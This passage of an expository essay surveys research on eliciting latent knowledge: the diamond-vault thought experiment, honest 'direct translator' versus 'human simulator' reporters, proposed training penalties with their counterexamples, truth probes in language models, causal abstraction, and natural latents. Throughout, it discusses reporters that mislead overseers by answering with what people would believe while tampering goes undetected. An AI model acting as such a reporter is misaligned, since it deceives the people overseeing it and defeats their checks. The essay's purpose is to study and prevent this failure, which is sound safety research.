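| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a badly made screen | Diamond on a visible screen | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering perfectly with the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

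The training data contain only cases like the first three, in which people can tell what happened. In these cases *T*(*z*) = *H*(*O*(*z*)), so both reporters answer every question correctly and the data give no basis for favoring either. Their answers differ when two descriptions look the same to people, *O*(*z*) = *O*(*z′*), but the diamond is present in one and missing in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer for both.

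The direct translator and the human simulator score equally when every label is correct, but labeling errors make training favor the simulator, which is the wrong model. Suppose people label 10,000 training questions and misleading footage causes them to get 20 wrong. Training penalizes the direct translator for its true answers to those 20, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets a perfect score.

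Christiano and colleagues think developers could make labeling errors rare. People could avoid penalizing an answer unless they are confident that another is clearly better, and an AI critic could point out how they might be wrong. The acceptable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If 10,000 examples are enough, a rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable, but a billion examples without a single mistake would require a rate of about one in a billion. Even with perfect labels, a reporter that predicts what people would say would fit the data as well as one that reports what is true.

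Harder training questions don't rule out a reporter that simulates an observer either. A person could operate the vault herself, try to fool an observer, and then label the result, since she knows what she did. Perhaps the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that someone might think of. If she exploits number 9 and the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90, he will miss it, and so will a reporter that simulates him. But a reporter that simulated an observer who checked all 100 would match every label, and would fail only on tampering that depends on something no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more, but the reporter could then simulate the better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues expect some gap to remain between what the AI knows and what people understand, because training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process that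 also explains it to people.

Friedl and colleagues proved a related theorem. Developers' feedback can't depend directly on facts they don't observe, so an agent that simulates the evaluation can get as much reward as an honest one. Therefore, no training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. The theorem doesn't imply that such training will fail, and it doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internals.

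### Unreported knowledge and missing knowledge

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor represents the fact that the diamond is gone, and they doubt that anyone can get it to report this. The objection about merging is that the predictor may not represent that fact at all.

They have no formal definition of "knows", but they list signs that together are strong evidence of it. One is that some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks the fact, which makes its forecasts more accurate. This sign is plausibly present for most tampering. If a thief puts a picture in front of the camera, a predictor that forecasts the footage correctly must have taken the picture into account.

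The claim that prediction forces an AI to represent what is true is less plausible once the tampering is complete. Suppose a thief rigs the camera to show an untouched diamond forever, and only then decides whether to take the real one. The later footage is the same either way, so a perfect predictor of it may represent both outcomes identically, and no reporter could then recover which one occurred.

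A model trained only to predict people is in this position much more often. Suppose it has to predict whether the owners will call the police or tell visitors that the diamond is safe. The owners act on what they believe, much as the donors act on the reports they see, so the model only needs to represent whether the owners believe the diamond is there. A direct translator attached to this model could translate only those beliefs, so it would give the same answers as the human simulator.

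The two problems therefore need different solutions. If the predictor represents the theft, developers need a better reporter. If it doesn't, they need to give it more evidence or something else to predict, such as the readings of a scale under the pedestal.

The two problems can overlap, because working out what people believe may involve working out what happened. A model that received a record of the thief's movements instead of the footage would have to infer what the camera recorded, and might compute the diamond's location in the process. But it would need the location only to the extent that it affected the footage.

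The same difficulty arises when a model imitates text, because it has to predict what people write whether or not it is true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appearing in training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes that wherever the data show that an author wrote X, the model must also have a separate latent variable for whether X is true.

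This design would keep the model from confusing "X is true" with "someone wrote X". But it supplies only that distinction, and the model still needs evidence to determine whether a particular claim is true.

### Penalties for complexity and computation

When two reporters fit the training data equally well, developers can try to penalize a feature that only the human simulator has. Christiano and colleagues considered several such penalties and looked for any case in which each would fail.

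Penalizing complexity might favor the direct translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a person's entire model of the world, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But this may fail if the predictor is very large, because the translator's complexity can grow with the gap between the human model and the predictor's, while the simulator's depends only on the human model. If the predictor describes a room in terms of physical fields, for example, the translator must get from fields to atoms, molecules and solid objects before it can count the people there.

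Christiano and colleagues make this more precise using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and explain the counts by imagining a few types of object, such as one with five cells that moves diagonally. To locate an object, the direct translator must store its exact pattern of cells, so the translator's complexity grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The human simulator has to store only the rules that people think objects follow, and the complexity of those rules grows more slowly, so the simulator is simpler than the translator if the objects are large enough.

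Developers could instead penalize the reporter's computation. A human simulator has to infer what happened from the footage, while a direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. But the inferences required in training may be easy. Some, such as reading an encrypted message, are practically impossible, but neither reporter could make those. If the rest take little computation, the simulator's running time stays fixed as the predictor grows, while the translator's may rise, so the penalty could end up favoring the simulator. Christiano and colleagues found this objection less conclusive than their earlier ones, since a clever choice of difficult training questions might still give the translator an advantage.

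A stricter version also penalizes the reporter for the computation the predictor used to produce whatever the reporter reads. The predictor computes the footage last, so a direct translator could answer as soon as the predictor had determined that a thief took the diamond, whereas a human simulator would have to wait for the footage in case it showed the theft.

This version also fails when the thief rigs the camera first, because what people will believe can be settled before what is true. Once he has rigged it, the owners are certain to go on believing that the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether he will take it. Suppose a reporter stops as soon as it can show *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that people will believe it is. It can answer "yes" at this point, before a direct translator can answer.

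Much ordinary deception is like this. If a contractor arranges to send donors good reports on a village well whether or not it works, he has determined what they will believe before the pump breaks.

### Questions with clear answers

Christiano and colleagues consider only questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what had happened. They call this the "narrow" version of the problem, and it covers many of the distinctions between real and fake that people value. For instance, footage of happy people might show automata or actors trained to look happy, and the reporter should be able to distinguish these from people living normal lives.

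The restriction doesn't require the AI to share people's theories. If people think that a bad vapor called miasma causes influenza, the AI doesn't have to explain viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, it may reasonably say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. It should not say this if someone poisoned the guests, because the pattern would then have a different cause.

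Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain make him pick 7 when someone asks him for a random number. "Chance" would be an acceptable explanation, because people have no better account of such choices anyway. But if a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls capital cities, it would be plainly false to say that he answers "Paris" because he learned it in school.

A narrow reporter leaves out some of the hardest distinctions people value. For example, whether an alien form of life matters morally may depend on concepts that nobody has yet, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect a narrow reporter to answer such questions. They think answers in clear cases may be enough. If people can tell that they are really safe and free to keep learning, they can leave the harder questions to their future selves. A narrow reporter could therefore be very useful for safety without representing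 everything people value.

### Later proposals

In early 2022, the center offered prizes for new solutions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample the center had already described. The center then gave a new counterexample to each family of winning proposals:

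- **Reward answers that help a second AI.** A direct translator's answers should be useful to another system that has to work out the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could send the same information in code, through its answers to questions that the footage doesn't settle.
- **Penalize sudden changes in the answer.** Imagine thieves who raise a screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter. By the tenth attempt it takes about 2 milliseconds and fits between two frames. A direct translator gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". But small changes inside the predictor need not correspond to small changes in the world. If it stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" changes very little inside it and a great deal in what it describes.
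- **Train a series of reporters.** Developers could start with a simple predictor, for which direct translation is easy, and update the reporter as the predictor grows. But the predictor might at some point start to use a completely different method, and simulating people could then be the easier way to interpret the new part.

Another idea was to train on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that the model would extrapolate to the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly gives a language model information about the quality of oversight for each training example, then asks for the judgment of an "ideal" evaluator when the model is in use. The Alignment Research Center had already warned that the simplest thing for a model to learn may be which labels tend to accompany each level of quality in the data. Asking for a level that never occurs in the data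 could then produce almost any answer.

These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. The center rejects a method if it can describe even one plausible case where the method fails, because it wants solutions that work for any AI system, however capable. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution meeting this standard was possible at perhaps 50 percent.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that people often misunderstand the human simulator as a reporter that wants to please. It describes the simulator as one example of a larger class of reporters that work out answers for themselves instead of looking them up in the predictor. Such a reporter might use concepts quite unlike a person's and have no tendency to flatter anyone. It would still fail on hard questions, because training on questions people can answer would give it roughly the abilities those questions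 require.

A reporter that simulates people will repeat their mistakes, so someone who knows how people go wrong can predict its errors. A reporter that does its own reasoning in some other way may make errors that no person would make. In both cases, the remedy is to connect the reporter's answers to what the predictor has worked out. Strengthening the reporter's tendency to tell the truth would not help.

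### Looking for truth inside language models

Researchers have tested whether language models represent truth separately from what they output. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*, a method for finding truth in a model's activations without using any correct answers. It presents each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", then searches for a measurement of the activations that assigns each version a probability of being true. The two probabilities must add up to about 1 and not both be close to one half, as they should if exactly one of the answers is right.

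Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that other things can also pass this test. For any feature of a question that is either present (*h* = 1) or absent (*h* = 0), such as a mention of a diamond, setting *p*₊ = *h* and *p*₋ = 1 − *h* satisfies the test perfectly. In their experiments, methods of this kind found whichever feature was most prominent in the activations. A person's beliefs about simple questions would also pass, because people rarely accept both a statement and its opposite. Farquhar and colleagues expected future methods without labels to have the same trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

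Labeled examples can help find what a model represents as true. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a weighted sum of a model's activations, to look for the correct answer. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranked a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probe recovered 89 percent of the gap in this score between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those used to train it.

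This is encouraging because it resembles the vault case, where developers also have to train on easy questions and rely on the answers to hard ones. But the researchers created the errors by training the model further. Their experiment tests whether one can read a truth that the model represents but doesn't output. It can't show whether a model that had only learned to predict Bob would also represent the truth.

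### Separating a character's belief from reality

A more direct test uses stories in which someone is mistaken. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 2024 experiments by Zhu and colleagues on two models with about 7 billion parameters each. Their probes could separately recover what the main character believed and what an all-knowing reader would know. Altering activations along the directions the probes had found changed the models' accuracy on questions about beliefs, including in tasks the probes had not been trained on. A follow-up study with more models found that the representation of the reader's view was fairly stable, but trivial changes in wording could disturb the representation of the character's belief. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) obtained similar readouts of a character's beliefs from a model that processes video.

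*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines how models keep what someone believes separate from what is true. In some of the study's stories, one character paints a cup blue, another paints it red, and an observer sees only one of them. The model has to say what color the observer thinks the cup is. The researchers varied the order of events, so a model could not succeed by repeating the last color mentioned.

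The three models with about 3 billion parameters failed this test. One was right 87 percent of the time overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on the order. Three models with about 7 billion parameters passed in either order, and larger commercial models made no errors. Changing which painter the observer had seen changed the model's answer in 99 percent of cases.

In other stories, the text gave both a character's belief about the cup's color and the real color. Steele and colleagues copied small parts of a model's internal state from one story to another and watched how its answers changed. They found two mechanisms:

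- One part of the state holds the color. Replacing it changed answers about reality almost as much as answers about belief, with 89 to 95 percent of the effect carrying over. It therefore has no label saying whether the color is real or only believed.
- Another part, active when the question arrives, selects which color to read. Altering it switched the answer from the character's belief to the real color, or the reverse, without bringing in a color from the other story.

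*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a related mechanism by which a model retrieves information from earlier in a story to answer questions about what a character believes.

These results are good evidence that a model trained on text can distinguish what people believe from what is true. They also suggest why a human simulator could be easy to learn. If larger systems store both kinds of information in the same place, a human simulator might differ from an honest reporter only in which kind it reads.

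But "reality" in these experiments is whatever the story states as fact. One sentence states that the cup is red, and another states that Anna thinks it is blue. A text written by the vault's deceived owners would contain only what they believed. The experiments show that models can distinguish a truth stated in the text from a character's error, which is easier than inferring a truth that every available author has missed.

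Further training can also change what a model treats as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites Slocum and colleagues' finding that training can implant false facts that then behave much like real knowledge. The implanted facts were fragile only when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. A false belief that fits everything else in the training data, as a careful deception would, may therefore be hard to tell from a true one by looking inside the model.

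### Errors in the other direction

When asked what someone believes, models sometimes answer with what is true instead. If a user states a false belief and then asks what she believes, the right answer is the false belief. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found that GPT-4 and other models often failed to acknowledge such beliefs, especially when users expressed them in the first person. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) studied the same error using 18 verbs of belief and instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The paper distinguishes this error from flattery because the model overrides the user's belief instead of agreeing with it.

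A human simulator answers with what people believe when it should give the truth, and these models make the reverse mistake. So how a model confuses the two depends on its training and the wording of the question. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Steele and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models and found that larger ones respond more to what a character is in a position to know. It also notes earlier findings that models do worse than people on such tasks and that small changes to a story can make them fail.

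### How far truth probes generalize

A probe could detect that a diamond is missing when people have been fooled only if it worked in cases unlike its training examples. Evidence on this is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe for each of several tasks and found that most failed on the other tasks. Most pairs of probes pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

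*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) got better results in more capable models. Probes trained only on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of them and on question answering. But the paper warns that probes may pick up something that merely accompanies truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes became much less reliable when judging a statement required even a few steps of computation. This seriously limits their use for the vault, where the important questions take a lot of working out.

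*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It argues that models contain some directions that track truth across many subjects and others that track it in only one. The general directions were useful for detecting falsehoods, but the specific ones had more influence on what the model said. It also found that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes the model represent sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, less like other falsehoods. A probe trained to recognize other falsehoods may therefore miss the ones that agree with what people already believe.

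## Containing a distinction and representing it in usable form

A model can distinguish every working well from every broken one and still contain nothing that anyone could identify as "the well works". This possibility counts against the third premise, which equates keeping a distinction with representing it. It also means that when a probe fails to find a distinction in a model, the model may treat the two cases alike, or it may distinguish them in a form the probe can't read.

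### A simulation made of molecules

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth imagined a model that simulates every molecule in some group of people. It predicts everything they do, including what they say about their values, so it has lost no information about those values. But it represents only molecules and the laws that govern them, with no part labeled "value".

Wentworth described human values as embedded in the simulation just as they are in physical people. The *embedding* is the rule that specifies which arrangements of molecules amount to someone wanting something. Anyone who wanted to use the simulated people's values as an AI's goal would have to supply this rule, because even an accurate simulation doesn't provide it.

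The rule for a village well might be fairly short: find the pump, simulate someone working the handle, and check whether water comes out. Nobody knows how to write the rule for "this donor wants the well to work". Wentworth pointed out that we don't even know what type of mathematical object to look for. Simulating the donor's answer to a question would be easier, but like a human simulator, it would only reveal what she would say.

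Wentworth nevertheless expected trained networks to have simple embeddings of many human concepts. Researchers had already found networks, trained only for prediction, in which the concept of a tree corresponded to one neuron or to one direction in the activity of a few neurons. His explanation was that "tree" summarizes the information about a tree that matters far away from it. Noise wipes out the effects of the molecules' exact positions before those effects reach a distant observer. A system without the capacity to simulate every molecule needs such summaries.

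He thought that "human" was a natural summary of the same kind, and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

Wentworth was much less confident about the next step, in which developers train a system on data about what people want and it learns to use the embedding. Such data are always an imperfect proxy for human values. They would have to be good enough to favor the embedded values over other goals, but noisy enough that the system could not do better by modeling how people produced the data. Wentworth warned that there might be no data that meet both conditions. He thought the most likely failure was a system that only appeared to do what people wanted.

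He gave this step a 10 to 20 percent chance of working if the simple embedding existed. Multiplying by the 70 percent chance that it exists gives 7 to 14 percent, consistent with his overall estimate of about 10 percent. He suggested perhaps half that in the long term, when the AI would also have to help align its successors. These were rough personal estimates from 2020. Later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he gave about a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky was basically right to expect AI systems to have alien concepts.

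### Dennett's Martians

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had discussed a similar case decades earlier. He argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent that has them, a method he called the *intentional stance*. The method seems to work even for a lectern, if we suppose that the lectern wants to stay where it is. Dennett excluded lecterns because the method doesn't help us predict anything about them that we couldn't already predict.

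*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* describes another objection that this answer invites. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict people from physics alone. The intentional stance would not improve their predictions, so people seem to be believers only from the point of view of less capable observers.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, replied that the Martians would be missing an objective pattern. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They could still fail to see that countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have placed the same order and had much the same effect on the market.

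Dennett also imagined a contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear a woman on the telephone confirm that someone is bringing the boss home within the hour, and ask for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to anyone without the concepts of belief and desire.

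Dennett (1991) proposed in *Real Patterns* that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every bit. Listing a picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits, but a much shorter description is enough if the picture consists of five black bars and a few stray dots. His larger example was a chess-playing computer built in the Game of Life. Predicting its behavior from the basic rules would mean updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who recognized it as a chess player could work out its most likely move in her head, though she would sometimes be wrong.

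One objection is that the Martians could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had moved his fingers differently. By repeating this for every variation, they could predict everything that the pattern predicts. All they lack is a summary, which is valuable only to someone who can't do the full calculation. The objection is right about prediction, although the pattern may exist whether or not anyone needs it. Either way, the Martians predict people perfectly without any category for buying, believing or wanting, so the third premise does not hold for every possible predictor.

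Dennett himself noticed a flaw in the contest, which is that a Martian who bets with a human is already treating her as someone with beliefs and desires. He concluded that any beings who communicate and form theories must have the concepts of belief and desire, even if they fail to apply them to us, but this conclusion does not cover a system that only predicts.

The Martians and the molecular simulation both have unlimited computing power. A real system has to summarize, and "this well works" and "he wants to be paid" are efficient summaries. But limited capacity also leads a system to discard distinctions that rarely affect behavior, such as whether a well that was reported to work actually does. The second premise is therefore safest for enormously detailed models, where the third is weakest. A smaller model keeps fewer distinctions, though it is more likely to represent them in a usable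 form.

### Four grades of representation

Let *g*(*s*) be a model's description of a state *s*, as before, and let *v*(*s*) be the side of a valued distinction that *s* falls on, such as "works" or "broken". The claim that the model represents the distinction can mean any of the following:

1. *Present*: states on opposite sides always get different descriptions, so some function of *g*(*s*), however complicated, gives *v*(*s*).
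2. *Computable*: someone could write down a procedure that gets *v*(*s*) from *g*(*s*), and could afford to run it.
3. *Readable*: a simple readout, such as a linear probe, gets *v*(*s*) from *g*(*s*).
4. *Used*: the model relies on the distinction. Changing the part of the description that carries it, and leaving the rest alone, changes the model's predictions as a real change in the world would.

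Suppose a model stores two numbers for each well. One records whether the report is good, and the other whether the report is accurate.

| State | Report good? | Report accurate? | Well works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, good report | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Broken, good report | 1 | 0 | No |
| Works, bad report | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Broken, bad report | 0 | 1 | No |

The well works exactly when the two numbers match, so its condition is present in them and takes very little computation to work out. But no linear probe can detect it, because a linear probe only checks whether a weighted total of the two numbers passes a threshold. Whatever the weights, the totals for the two working wells have the same sum as the totals for the two broken ones, so the probe can't put both working wells above the threshold and both broken wells below it. This model makes every distinction that the full ontology makes,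 but describes the wells in different terms.

Whether a distinction can be read out of a system is also separate from whether the system uses it. Linear readouts recovered Othello boards accurately, but this did not show that the networks used the board to choose moves. In the molecular simulation, breaking the simulated pump would change everything that followed, although no simple readout would detect that the pump was broken.

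The argument from prediction shows only that a perfect predictor must contain the distinctions that affect the behavior it predicts. To help with alignment, a distinction must also be at least computable from the model, and preferably readable. Engineers can't direct a system toward working wells unless they can get the wells' condition from its model with a reasonable amount of computation. The model should also use the distinction in its own predictions. If it doesn't rely on the signal that engineers read out, that signal could stop matching the wells' condition in new cases without making the model's predictions any worse.

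### Maps from a model's states to human variables

The most developed way to test for use is *causal abstraction*, which compares a detailed system with a simpler description of it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it using two maps. One, τ, takes each state of the detailed system to a state of the simpler description. The other, ω, takes each intervention on the detailed system to an intervention on the simpler one. The maps must satisfy

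τ(detailed system after intervention *i*) = simpler description after intervention ω(*i*).

Intervening on the detailed system and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the simpler description. The simpler description then matches the detailed system both in what does happen and in what would happen under each of these interventions.

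One example is a small neural network that takes two pairs of numbers and checks whether both pairs are equal or both are unequal. For each pair, one unit is active only if the first number is larger, and another only if the second is larger. The simpler description keeps the four inputs and the final answer, but replaces each pair's two units with a single variable, "equal" or "unequal". The map τ sets this variable by checking whether the two units have the same value. The variable doesn't record how far apart the numbers are, just as a human description of a well leaves out the positions of its molecules.

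For the model that stores whether a report is good and whether it is accurate, τ could map (good, accurate) to (good, works). We could test this map on a working well with a good report, which is (1, 1) in both the model and the human description. Changing "works" to "broken" in the human description gives (1, 0), which translates back to a good but inaccurate report, also stored as (1, 0). If the model then predicts that an honest inspector would find the pump broken, the map has passed one test. It would have to pass similar tests for other wells and other changes.

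This map is simple, but a map from molecules to human values would be very long. Wentworth considered an extreme case in which a faithful translation of human concepts might be too long to fit inside the AI. He thought that Yudkowsky held a less extreme view, expecting a long translation that developers would have to specify very precisely.

No map, however long, can recover a distinction that the model's descriptions leave out. If the model merges a working well with a broken one, then *g*(*s*) = *g*(*s′*) although *v*(*s*) ≠ *v*(*s′*). A map gives only one answer for each description, so it can't return "works" for one well and "broken" for the other. Better tools or more computing power might help to find a complicated map, but recovering the distinction from a report-only model requires new evidence or a change to the model.

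### When any map will do

If engineers may use a map of any complexity, the test becomes too easy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied a common version of this test. The researcher chooses an algorithm that the network might be following and trains a reversible map that rewrites the network's internal state as new variables, some of which stand for a step in the algorithm. The researcher then replaces the values of those variables with values from a different input, maps the variables back to an internal state, and runs the rest of the network. The score is how often the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same replacement.

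They proved that, under five assumptions, a map with a perfect score exists for any network and any algorithm:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Every layer of the network gives each input a different internal state.
- In every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
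- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, if every input produces a unique internal state, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from that state, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an internal state that makes the network give that answer. A passing test result then reflects computation done by the map rather than the network.

Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. In one task, a network received two pairs of inputs and had to tell whether the pairs were alike, meaning that both contained equal inputs or both contained unequal inputs. Complicated maps scored over 80 percent even on untrained networks. But no map scored much above 50 percent with an algorithm that copies the first input, and the researchers suspected this was because their maps were not powerful enough.

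In another task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name the recipient, Juana. Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Complicated maps scored perfectly on untrained models of every size, although the two smallest models could not do the task even after training. For the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, so restricting the maps made the test much more informative.

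The presence of a distinction in a network's internal state is therefore weak evidence that the network understands it. An untrained network that gives every text a different internal state contains any distinction that the text settles, yet it has learned nothing about people. The theorem assumes that every input has its own internal state, so it doesn't apply to distinctions lost when a network gives different inputs the same state. It also doesn't cover facts that the input leaves open. For example, a network that keeps every word of a good report about a well may still have no way to tell whether the well works.

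Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem a dilemma. In the model that stores whether reports are good and whether they are accurate, linear maps would not recover the condition of the wells, while unrestricted maps would recover almost anything. Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off and never settled it. Their proposals included measuring how accuracy rises with a probe's complexity and checking how well the probe could memorize arbitrary labels.

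Testing the map on new cases partly addresses the problem, because the theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues also argue that which maps to allow is best studied in connection with generalization and prediction. They trace the worry to older debates in philosophy, where a loose enough mapping seemed to make almost any physical system count as running almost any program.

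Linear maps also have problems. *Parasite Features* (2026) considers a model with an extra neuron that has no effect on its output. A linear map can represent a single feature as a direction halfway between this inert neuron and the direction that carries the relevant information. Intervening on that feature could change the model's behavior, even though part of the feature has no effect. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the maps between a given pair of causal models are not unique, so even a valid map may be one of several.

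### Predicting people without their preferences

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues gave the example of an AI that predicts people using principles that don't involve individual preferences. For instance, such a system might predict donations from how giving spreads through a town, using variables that describe groups of households and don't correspond to anything in any one donor's mind.

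A system that predicts every donor's behavior perfectly must describe donors differently if their preferences lead them to behave differently. It contains information about those preferences insofar as they affect behavior, but that information may be spread across many variables that also reflect other things. There may be no simple way to read it out, and the system may have no part that represents what a particular donor wants.

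A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argued that an efficient predictor should include people's values as fairly explicit variables, because people are enough like agents pursuing goals that modeling them this way saves computation. It should even help to represent values that people struggle to express, just as knowing the right answer to a math problem helps someone predict students' mistakes. This is plausible for systems that have to predict individuals in varied situations, but less convincing for a system that predicts only total donations, since it may not need to model individuals at all.

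An engineer could also try to extract a donor's preferences from an alien sociology's predictions. The engineer could use it to predict whether she would renew if an inspector told her that her well was broken, or whether she would pay $10 to find out if it was. With enough of these predictions, the engineer could build a record of what the donor would do in every situation.

But even a complete record does not determine her values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behavior as the product of two things: a *reward function*, *R*, which scores outcomes or actions according to what the person values, and a *planner*, *p*, which turns those values into behavior. If π is the complete record, then *p*(*R*) = π. An observer sees only π, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce it. Three of them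 fit anyone:

- The person is perfectly rational, and values doing exactly what she does in each situation.
- The person is perfectly irrational, and always does what she values least. Her values are the reverse of those in the rational case.
- The person's values have no effect on what she does, so they could be anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Each of these pairs takes only slightly more information to describe than the behavior itself, so each is about as simple as an explanation can be. The intuitive explanation, in which a person has reasonable values and makes certain kinds of mistakes, is likely to be more complex because it has to separate the values from the mistakes. They concluded that inferring values requires further assumptions about how people's behavior relates to what they want.

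A donor to a charity that builds wells may renew after every good report because she wants working wells and trusts the reports, or because she just likes good reports. If she also pays for inspections and stops giving when an inspector finds a broken pump, most people would conclude that she wants working wells. They are assuming that she is fairly rational and acts for the sake of results. Without that assumption, her behavior fits equally well with a love of paying inspectors and canceling donations after bad news.

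Dennett accepted a milder kind of uncertainty. He imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman named Ella. Each predicts her behavior well overall, and each is sometimes right where the other is wrong. Dennett held that there might be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs. In *True Believers*, however, he considered the possibility of radically different interpretations with equal support to be negligible in practice for creatures as complex as people.

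He may be right if observers have to interpret people as roughly rational. But that is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say can't be inferred from behavior alone. A system trained on only part of a person's behavior may still adopt it, because a model of her reasons often helps predict what she will do in new situations, as with Miriam and the flu vaccine.

This uncertainty affects values more than distinctions. Every interpretation of the donor who pays for inspections has to separate "the inspector found a working pump" from "the inspector found a broken one", because she acts differently in the two cases. The interpretations differ on whether she cares about the pump, the inspection or neither. An engineer who already knows that donors care about working wells can look for that distinction in a model, but learning from the model which of its many distinctions people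 care about requires assumptions that its predictions can't provide.

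## When two models that predict equally well must share a distinction

Models that make the same predictions can use very different latent variables, but Wentworth and Lorell proved that, under certain conditions, some distinctions must appear in all of them.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each uses a latent variable to explain why *X*₁ and *X*₂ are correlated, but their latents may be very different. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks some numbers come from repeated rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Alice wants to know whether Bob's latent *determines* hers, meaning that anyone who knew his could work out hers.

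The answer depends on two properties that a latent can have:

- *Mediation*: the observables are independent given the latent, so that *P*(*x*₁, *x*₂ | latent) = *P*(*x*₁ | latent) × *P*(*x*₂ | latent). The die's bias mediates between the first 500 rolls and the next 500, because the early rolls tell someone who knows the bias nothing more about the later ones.
- *Redundancy*: each observable determines the latent by itself, so that the latent equals both *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. The color of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant over small patches of the bicycle, since any one patch shows it.

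A *natural latent* is redundant across the parts of a system and mediates between them. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. It is redundant because any sizable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it very precisely. It mediates because, once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about the motions in a distant chunk. A complete list of the molecules' motions would also mediate, but it isn't redundant because no single chunk reveals it. A constant is redundant but doesn't mediate, because it accounts for none of the correlation between chunks.

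### Why every mediator contains what is redundant

The central theorem states that if *M* mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and *R* is redundant over them, then *M* determines *R*.

When *M* is fixed, the two observables are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But both always equal *R*. If *R* equals *r* with probability *p*, the probability that both functions give *r* is *p*, because they are always equal, and also *p*², because they are independent. So *p* = *p*², which means *p* is 0 or 1. *R* therefore has only one possible value for each value of *M*.

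The translation theorem follows. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it as long as his mediates. Bob's latent therefore contains all the information in Alice's, and it may contain much more.

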